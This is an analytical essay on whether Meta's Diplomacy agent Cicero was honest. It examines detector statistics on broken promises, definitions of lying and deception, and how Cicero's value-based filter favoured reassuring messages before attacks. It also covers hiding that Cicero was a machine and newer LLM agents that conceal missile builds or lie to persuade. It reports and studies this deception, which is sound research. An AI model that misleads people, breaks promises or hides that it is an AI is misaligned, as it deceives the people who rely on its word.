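The detector flagged broken commitments in a smaller share of Cicero's messages than of people's. But in a test, only 51% of the messages the detector flagged contained a broken commitment, and it found 71% of the cases that experts had identified. If those rates apply to Cicero's 6,960 messages to people, about 38 of them (0.5%) contained a broken commitment.

The comparison with people depends on how accurate the detector was for each group and how broken commitments are counted. If half of the detector's flags on Cicero's messages were correct but only 30% of those on people's were, the two rates would be equal. That could happen if people wrote more loosely, making their messages harder to translate into moves. Counting by player narrows the gap because Cicero wrote about twice as much as a person did. The detector flagged an average of 1.3 broken commitments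 per game for each copy of Cicero and 1.4 for each person.

A player can break a commitment without having lied, for example by sincerely promising to move to Sweden and then rushing to defend Denmark instead. The detector also misses a lot, because it recognizes only promises about particular moves and looks back only as far as the previous message. In one example, a human Italy accepted an alliance with Cicero's Turkey without meaning it, and the detector found no commitment to check.

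Cicero was also less persuasive than human players. The researchers recorded each player's intended orders before the talks, then counted how often players adopted a suggested move they had not already planned. People adopted 10.9% of Cicero's suggestions and 21.1% of other people's. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), Jonathan May, who worked on the study, said Cicero "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous" and doesn't react much to what others say.

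#### Recognizing the machine

Wongkamjan and colleagues also asked players to guess which of their opponents were machines. The players' average F-score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.58 after the first movement turn to 0.81 by the end of the game. People playing against Cicero for the first time reached 0.77. The researchers conclude that people can reliably identify Cicero once they know it might be playing.

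The final score is less impressive than it sounds, because a human player typically faced four copies of Cicero and only two other people. If the score measures how well players picked out Cicero, labeling all six opponents as machines would have given a precision of 67%, a recall of 100% and an F-score of 0.80. The improvement during the game suggests that players learned something from Cicero's messages or moves, but they may also have realized how many machines there were.

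Even so, the result limits what can be concluded from Meta's league, where 82 opponents failed to expose Cicero as a machine. Those players had no particular reason to look for one, so their failure is weak evidence that the filters had removed everything strange.

#### Reducing Cicero's communication

The study varied communication only in the 180 games that copies of Cicero played among themselves, so it did not test what would happen if Cicero sent fewer or simpler messages to people. In each game, three of the seven copies could send messages and the other four stayed silent. The three either wrote in full English, wrote only about moves, or sent random messages from old games.

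Messages restricted to moves did best, but their advantage over random messages was small, with a plausible range from 0.5 fewer supply centers to 0.9 more. Full English was not measurably better than random text either. These games are a poor guide to play with people, because a human ally who received random messages would probably stop cooperating.

Wongkamjan and colleagues planned to run five to ten more games in which Cicero could send people only messages about moves. Cicero had won 20 of the original 24 games, so this few additional games could reveal only a large drop in its performance. They would also test the value of conversation in general rather than the contribution of the filters.

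### How typical the examples were

Park and colleagues chose their cases because they were deceptive, so the cases can't show how often Cicero deceived anyone. If "never intentionally backstab" means that Cicero would not attack a player to whom it had promised peace, the Russian case alone disproves it. But a handful of examples from 40 games can't refute "largely honest", which is a claim about frequency.

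The detector's rates suggest that such examples shouldn't be hard to find. If it had flagged Cicero's league messages as often as it flagged Cicero's messages to people in the later study, it would have picked out about 40 of the 5,277, or one per game. A reader of the logs could therefore collect a long list of Cicero's broken promises, even though Cicero broke few of the promises it made. A list for the human players would probably be at least as long, but Park and colleagues don't make that comparison.

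A low rate of broken commitments can also be misleading, because it gives a greeting the same weight as a promise not to attack. Cicero sent a lot of small talk, which lowered the rate without making its promises more reliable. The share of promises Cicero kept would be a better measure, but neither group of researchers reports it. The detector might also have missed the most serious case Park and colleagues describe, since France's offer to defend England was conditional and may not have specified a move.

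Neither study separates promises that were false when Cicero sent them from promises that it later abandoned, so the share of its broken promises that it was already planning to break is unknown. Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded 2,632 sets of orders that Cicero was planning before negotiations, but used them to measure persuasion. Finding that share would require comparing each promise with the intent behind that particular message.

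## Whether filtering counts as honesty

People can mislead a rival without saying anything false, and they can break promises that they meant at the time. Cicero's filters worked mainly against false statements about its own moves and did little about broken promises. The value-based filter also made Cicero more likely to keep quiet about an attack. Whether Cicero counts as honest therefore depends on whether honesty requires more than avoiding false statements.

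### Lying, deceiving, withholding and breaking promises

The *Science* paper calls Cicero "largely honest" without defining the term. It could mean meeting any of these standards:

- Not lying. In the traditional definition, which James Mahon gives in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a lie is a statement that the speaker believes false, made to another person so that they will believe it. A lie that nobody believes is still a lie. Silence isn't one, unless people have agreed to use it as a signal.
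- Not deceiving. Traditionally, deceiving means intentionally causing a belief that the deceiver knows or thinks is false. A person can deceive without making a statement, but only if someone ends up with a false belief.
- Volunteering relevant truths. This means telling people what they would want to know even if they haven't asked. Friends may owe each other this, but rivals in a game usually don't.
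- Keeping promises. Park and colleagues point out that an honest commitment has two parts, because the speaker has to mean it and then has to carry it out.

An example in Mahon's article shows how someone can deceive without lying. John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. That is true, but she also went out with him last night. Mary hasn't lied, but she has deceived John if he concludes that she hasn't seen Valentino. Philosophers call this kind of misleading truth a palter.

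The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan defined deception much more broadly in 1977. In their account, one person can deceive another by causing them to gain a false belief, keep a false belief, lose a true belief or go without a true belief. Allowing any of these to happen also counts, so a player who says nothing about a coming attack would deceive the victim. Mahon notes the objection that ignorance differs from error. Not knowing the capital of Estonia, for example, is different from thinking it is Riga.

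Diplomacy blurs that distinction because every player has to submit orders. A player who leaves Munich undefended because they never considered a French attack acts just like one who is sure that France won't attack.

Francis Ward and colleagues proposed a definition in 2023 that looks only at behavior, so that it can apply to AI systems. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, restate it. An agent S deceives a target T about a proposition if three conditions hold:

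1. S intentionally causes T's decision or action.
2. T believes the proposition, and it is false.
3. S does not believe it.

Here, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though the claim were true and would act differently if it learned the claim was false. It causes an outcome intentionally if that outcome is its reason for choosing one action over another. The test is whether the agent would have been just as content with the other action if the outcome had been guaranteed either way. If so, it intended the outcome.

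### The argument that Cicero was honest about its plans

The case for Cicero's honesty can be put as a short argument:

1. An honest speaker does not assert what it believes to be false.
2. Cicero's planned move is its belief about what it will do.
3. The filters remove messages that contradict the planned move.
4. So Cicero is honest about its plans.

The team never put it this way, but Mike Lewis came close in a 2022 post, cited by Park and colleagues, when he wrote of Cicero that "all its messages correspond to actions it currently plans to take".

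#### Is it enough not to assert falsehoods?

Honest people don't assert what they believe is false, but Mary didn't either. The conclusion that filtering made Cicero honest follows only if honesty requires nothing more.

A defender of Cicero can reply with the narrower claim that it doesn't lie about its plans. Honesty about plans would still be valuable to an ally deciding whether to rely on a specific offer of support. But "largely honest" is a broader claim, which most readers would take to exclude answers like Mary's.

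#### Is the plan a belief?

This premise holds fairly well for the current turn. If the turn ended now, Cicero would play its latest plan, so it acts as though the plan were true. Bakhtin and colleagues also had the planner produce only one set of orders for Cicero, to keep its words and behavior consistent.

But a single plan doesn't indicate how firm it is. Suppose attacking Munich has an expected score of 0.201 and holding has 0.200. Cicero plans to attack, but the next message it receives could easily reverse that. A careful person would say "probably", but the dialogue model had no input indicating when to hedge, so its messages could convey more certainty than the plan warranted. Seana Shiffrin, whom Mahon quotes, counts it as lying to assert something without qualification while having no view on whether it is true. Her charge doesn't quite apply to Cicero, because it did have a plan.

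The premise fails for later turns because the planner didn't choose those orders. They came from a model trained to predict which moves a human player's next message would be about. If Cicero wrote in spring, "I'll help you into Warsaw in the fall", the intent behind those words was a guess at what a person in its position would be discussing, and the planner had not evaluated the move. Statements about anything beyond the next movement turn had no intent behind them.

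Cicero had no plan either to keep or to break such a promise, so the promise wasn't exactly a lie, but it wasn't sincere either. Alliances and non-aggression pacts consist largely of promises like this.

#### Do the filters remove contradictions?

They probably remove most of the few that remain after conditioning on the plan.

The intent-correspondence filter tests how a message changes the forecast of Cicero's move, not whether the message is true, so it is closer to a test for deception than a test for lying. It can reject a true but misleading message. "I need my army in Burgundy to watch Marseilles" might be true, but the filter would reject it if it made Cicero's planned attack on Munich seem unlikely enough. The filter can also pass a lie that is too implausible to change the forecast.

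The filter is also unlikely to stop a message that misreports what Italy said or invents a reason for an attack, because such a message doesn't have to affect the forecast of Cicero's own move.

#### What remains of the conclusion

After these corrections, the argument supports the narrower claim that Cicero seldom told players it would make a move in the current turn that it wasn't planning when it wrote the message. The published evidence is consistent with that claim, and many human players misstate their plans more often.

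The claim leaves out the advice that Cicero gave. When it suggested moves to another player, it chose the plausible ones that were best for itself. Suppose one plausible set of orders would give Italy and Cicero an expected score of 0.19 each, and another would give Italy 0.16 and Cicero 0.20. Cicero would propose the second. If the dialogue model added "this is your best option", the statement would be false by the planner's own figures, and no filter checked the statement against those figures. Requiring moves to be plausible did rule out most ruinous advice. The team also described Cicero as "helpful", but it was helpful only where that suited it.

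### Three messages to Germany

In this invented example, Cicero plays France and plans to move its army from Burgundy to Munich with support from Ruhr. Germany has armies in Munich and Berlin. If Berlin supports Munich, the attack fails.

Suppose that the action model gives the attack an 8% probability before Cicero writes. Cicero's expected score is 0.21 if Germany doesn't support Munich and 0.17 if it does. The dialogue model produces these three candidates, along with five harmless ones:

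| Candidate message | Probability of the attack afterwards | Chance that Germany supports Munich | Cicero's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm coming for Munich this turn." | 60% | 85% | 0.176 |
| "I promise I'll stay out of Munich." | 2% | 15% | 0.204 |
| "Glad we've had a quiet border so far." | 7.7% | 30% | 0.198 |

The intent-correspondence filter rejects the promise because the promise lowers the probability of the planned attack by 0.06, more than the permitted 0.005. The value-based filter rejects the warning, which has the lowest expected score. The friendly remark passes both filters.

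The limit of 0.005 also restricts how friendly a remark can be. "You're the last person I'd want to fight" might lower the probability of the attack to 6%, and the filter would reject it even though it promises nothing. If the predictions are accurate, a remark that passes the filter can't do much to lull Germany. This is the best argument that Cicero's filters did more than prevent lies, though it depends on a model that often mispredicted how people would react.

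Here is how the three messages fare under each standard, if Cicero had sent them and then attacked:

| Standard | Warning | Promise | Friendly remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not lying | Meets it | Fails | Meets it, if the border has been quiet |
| Not intentionally causing a false belief | Meets it | Fails if Germany believes it | Depends on its effect on Germany |
| Chisholm and Feehan's account of deception | Meets it | Fails if Germany remains unaware of the attack | Fails if Germany remains unaware of the attack |
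| Ward's account of deception | Meets it | Fails if it changes Germany's orders | Depends on the alternative |
| Volunteering relevant truths | Meets it | Fails | Fails |
| Keeping promises | No promise made | Fails | No promise made |

Whether the remark causes a false belief depends on what Germany thought beforehand. If Germany was worried about Munich and the remark reassured it, Cicero misled Germany. If Germany already trusted France and had no reason to change its mind, the remark made no difference, but Chisholm and Feehan would still call this deception because Cicero allowed a false belief to continue.

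Ward's definition gives a less obvious result. The value-based filter scores the remark above the warning only because Germany responds differently to each. If Germany were certain to leave Munich unsupported, both messages would score the same, so by Ward's test, influencing Germany's orders is the reason for the choice. Germany also acts as though no attack were coming, while Cicero doesn't. The remaining condition is that the remark caused Germany's orders. It did when compared with sending the warning, but it may have had no effect when compared with sending nothing.

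Comparing the remark with the warning would make every player who keeps an attack secret a deceiver, which is too broad a use of the word. It is fairer to compare the remark with sending no message, so that it counts as deceptive only if it leaves Germany less wary than silence would have.

Cicero could also stay silent. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, a Diplomacy expert on the Cicero team, recalls that it generally wouldn't lie about its plans but sometimes withheld messages or left out information when honesty would have hurt it. His account fits the filters well but the timing of messages less well, because the model that controlled when messages were sent didn't receive Cicero's plans.

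Cicero also tried to message any player it initially planned to support or to join in attacking someone else, but it had no such rule for players it planned to attack. Its silence was therefore slight evidence that it had no cooperative plan, and could sometimes give a victim a hint.

### Judging Cicero by its effects

Starace and colleagues classify Cicero as deceptive because of what it leads people to accept, regardless of what its designers intended. They propose a four-level risk scale for research on deceptive AI, modeled on the safety levels of biology laboratories. They give Cicero a 2 on all five criteria: the ethical principles at stake, how severe the possible harm is, how reversible it is, how many people it could affect, and how vulnerable those people are. The harm in the game was small and ended when the game did, but they think others could adapt Cicero's method of writing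 messages from a hidden plan to manipulate people elsewhere.

They locate the deception in the value-based filter. They write that when Cicero is hostile, the filter rejects messages that would reveal this, and the remaining messages suggest cooperation while Cicero carries out a contradictory plan. They are right to focus on the filter, because it worked the same way in every game, while a broken promise in a game log might be an accident. They are also right that designers' good intentions don't make a system honest.

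Starace and colleagues make the filter sound much stricter than it was. It acted only occasionally and left most candidate messages in place. They also write that nobody anticipated the deception, although the filter's purpose was to hide hostile plans. They call their verdict "unambiguous" but also say that Ward's definition can separate deception from concealment. The friendly remark to Germany is close to the boundary between the two.

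Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, which doesn't require intent. Nearly everything said in Diplomacy serves some other outcome, so the main question for Cicero is whether it caused false beliefs systematically. The value-based filter is better evidence of a systematic effect than their examples from the game logs, because it made Cicero slightly but consistently more likely to send messages that left its victims unprepared.

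That push doesn't fit their term "learned deception" very well, because while Cicero's dialogue model may have learned double-dealing from human players, Meta's engineers wrote the rule for dropping low-scoring messages.

Meta's phrase is easier to defend in its original context. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that dishonesty is commonplace in Diplomacy and that Cicero nevertheless reached human level while being "largely honest and helpful". That is plausible as a claim about how often Cicero lied about its moves, but not established as a claim about deception, because nobody has counted how often its truthful or vague messages misled people.

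### Did the players agree to it?

All Diplomacy players know that the rules permit lying. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius held that an untruth isn't strictly a lie if the hearer has consented to hear untruths. The philosopher Thomas Carson describes two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate their limits and know this about each other. When one says "That is the highest I can go", Carson doesn't count it as a lie, because in that setting the speaker isn't guaranteeing that it is true.

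Diplomacy players are not much like Carson's negotiators, because most of what they tell each other is true and they risk their armies by relying on it. A player who writes "I'll support you into Belgium" is asking for trust, and usually gets some. Players accept the risk of being lied to when they join the game, but they don't agree to treat everyone's word as worthless.

The appeal to consent is also a weak defense of Meta's claim. If nothing players say in Diplomacy can be a lie, then every player is truthful and Cicero's honesty was no achievement. Consent is more relevant to whether deception in the game is wrong. It excuses Cicero's surprise attacks and withheld warnings, and would have excused false promises too, but it doesn't make any of them honest.

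### Can a system without beliefs lie?

By the traditional definition, a liar must believe a statement is false and intend someone to accept it. If Cicero had no beliefs or intentions, it could not lie. But it couldn't be honest either, except in the sense that a thermometer can be accurate, so the team's description of Cicero as honest and the critics' accusations would both be misplaced.

Park and colleagues first appeal to functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, not what it is made of. On this view, a machine has beliefs if it has states that function as beliefs. They also argue that it needn't matter whether a machine has beliefs. Even if a language model only plays a role or predicts the next word, people can still observe whether its output leaves them with true or false beliefs.

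Functionalism suits Cicero's plans unusually well. Each plan was a specific piece of data that changed with new information, shaped Cicero's messages and determined its orders. An engineer could read the plan and compare it with what Cicero wrote, which nobody can do with a human player's intentions.

The traditional definition of lying, which requires speakers to believe that what they say is false, doesn't fit the rest of Cicero's conversation well. When Cicero blamed an absence on a phone call with its girlfriend, no part of the system represented where it had been, so it didn't believe the statement was false and wasn't lying by that definition. Carson's broader definition also covers false statements that the speaker doesn't believe to be true. It would include the claim about the phone call, if Cicero can vouch for a statement at all.

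Taken strictly, the traditional definition also means that people can't lie to something they believe is a robot, as Mahon notes. Yet the volunteers in the later study by Wongkamjan and colleagues knew that many of their opponents were machines and still labeled some of their own messages to them as lies. Evidently, people don't ordinarily use the word "lie" so strictly.

### Concealing that Cicero was a machine

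The league players consented to a game with lying in it, but not to a machine as an opponent.

Bakhtin and colleagues give two reasons for not telling players during the games that Cicero was an AI. They wanted to see whether it could pass as human in a blind test, and they expected disclosure to make the comparison with human players unfair. They expected this because several players in their earlier experiments, which used a version of Diplomacy without conversation, said they had tried to identify the bot in order to attack it. The team told the participants at the end of the study and offered them ways to get in touch.

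None of the message filters addressed this concealment. The nonsense classifiers even helped maintain it, because they had learned to favor messages that looked human. If a player had asked Cicero whether it was a bot, "no" would have been a normal human answer. It would have fit the board and the plan, and probably wouldn't have hurt Cicero's position. The published filters had no basis for blocking that answer unless it contained a blocked word.

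The team did more than stay silent about Cicero being an AI. It also used a model trained on the timing of people's messages to decide when Cicero should write. In explaining that model, the team warned in the supplement that an unnatural rhythm of messages might reveal that the agent wasn't human.

By Chisholm and Feehan's standard, this was deception, because the players went on believing that all their opponents were human. Starace and colleagues also say that Cicero deceived people about its identity. It makes more sense to attribute this deception to the researchers, because Meta chose to run the test anonymously. Cicero had no option of playing openly, and it never chose messages based on whether they would make people think it was human.

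Cicero also won most of its games against the forewarned players in the later study by Wongkamjan and colleagues, which weakens the argument about fairness. Meta could have warned the league that bots were taking part without identifying them, although this might have made the results harder to interpret. A warning would also have defeated the other purpose, because people who expect a bot will look for one.

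The supplement mentions that mandatory disclosure of bots in commercial and political settings could protect against manipulative AI. Park and colleagues want laws that require it. A research study in a game league is a milder case, because the players have little at stake and are told about the bot at the end. But however accurate Cicero's messages about Munich were, a player who spent two hours negotiating with it could not have taken into account that it was a bot.

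### Making broken promises costly

Cicero's filters checked messages before it sent them. Another approach is to punish agents after they break their word. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, tested this at DeepMind with agents that played Diplomacy without natural language.

Their agents negotiated through formal contracts about the next turn. Each contract listed the orders that each of two players was permitted to give, and a player broke it by giving any other order. In one version, the only contract on offer was peace, which forbade each player to enter the other's occupied provinces or supply centers, or to help anyone else do so. In the other, a contract specified what every unit of both players would do.

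To find good contracts, the agents simulated how the turn might go under different agreements and looked for deals close to the Nash bargaining solution. In game theory, this is the deal with the highest product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. If one deal would raise the players' chances of winning by 4 and 1 percentage points, and another would raise both by 2.5, the products are 4 and 6.25, so the second deal is better by this standard. Cicero would instead have picked whichever plausible deal gave it the most.

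When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often over 10,000 games as identical agents that couldn't. With peace contracts alone, they won up to 1.56 times as often.

Kramár and colleagues then let agents break their contracts. Even simple "deviators", which agreed to a deal and then ignored it when that helped them, won almost three times as often as agents that always kept their word. Next, the researchers gave the other agents a tendency to retaliate. When most of the players punished broken contracts, the simple deviators won less often than the agents that kept theirs.

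A deviator that had adapted to these punishing opponents did best by breaking its agreements very rarely, and it still kept a slight advantage over them. Punishing also hurt the punishers' own play, so a population of them would not be completely stable if its members could learn. Punishment made it profitable to keep most agreements, but an agent that keeps promises for this reason will presumably break one when the gain is large enough.

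This approach addresses broken promises, which Cicero's filters did almost nothing to prevent, but it would have been difficult to apply to Cicero. Someone first has to establish that a player broke a promise, and "I'll have your back in the North Sea" is much harder to check than a list of permitted orders. Punishment also deters only agents that can foresee it or learn from it. Cicero's planning took no account of grudges, so punishment by human players would not have made it more reliable.

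Nor would punishment do much about withholding. The friendly remark to Germany breaks no contract, and neither does silence.

### Language models that keep private notes

Newer Diplomacy agents are often general-purpose language models with no special training for the game. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets such models play the full game, including conversation. It gives each model a description of the board, a list of legal moves and a private strategic diary. The model also rates every other player on a five-point scale from enemy to ally. Researchers can therefore compare a model's private notes with the messages it sent to other players and the moves it then made.

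In their main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a smaller model, with three rounds of negotiation per turn. Two models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2, did about equally well. The researchers suspected that o3's good relations with its neighbors made it reluctant to take their territory, so they repeated the test without negotiation. Its lead over Kimi-K2 grew from 0.65 points to 3.1 on a score that combines survival, supply centers and speed of victory. Only the larger lead was statistically significant (p = 0.021), and the researchers report no test of whether the two leads differed. If their explanation is right, o3's friendly talk constrained its moves, while Cicero's hardly did.

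Another of their experiments shows why a model might learn to lie. They set up a position in which every other player regarded Turkey as an enemy, then told the model playing Turkey to win them over by a particular method. Mistral-Small, another small model, played all the others. Lying and sincere apology worked markedly better than reasoning or appeals to fairness or empathy. The researchers caution that other models might respond differently. But if lies work this well on the other players, training an agent to win would probably teach it to lie, unless something else penalized lying.

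Two studies of other games compare messages directly with actions. *Age of LLM* (2026) had models play a two-player strategy game in which each side sees only part of the map. The researchers matched every message with what its sender did in the same half-turn. Models announced building missile silos much less often than they announced other routine actions, and they often chatted about the economy while building them, though nobody had told them to hide anything. They announced 48% of missile launches. The pattern is the same as in Cicero's friendly remark before an attack, but no filter produced it here. The researchers don't claim this proves that the models intended to conceal anything.

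The study also counts about 28% of the losing side's final messages as bluffs, meaning they contained threats or boasts. This figure doesn't measure lying, since a threat can be sincere.

*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) looked at the reasoning that models wrote before acting in simple two-player games. The reasoning was significantly longer when a model's action didn't match its message. Deliberate deception could explain the extra length, but so could a hard decision or a change of mind. To tell which, someone would have to read the reasoning and check whether the model had already chosen its action when it sent the message.

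A model's private diary could in principle show how many broken promises were false from the start, which the Cicero studies left open. But a diary is only more text from the model, and Park and colleagues cite research in which models gave explanations that didn't reflect how they had reached their answers. A model might write "keep peace with Germany" in its diary and attack anyway, without having planned any deceit. Cicero's intents were narrower than a diary but more dependable evidence, because they came from the same planning system that chose its orders.
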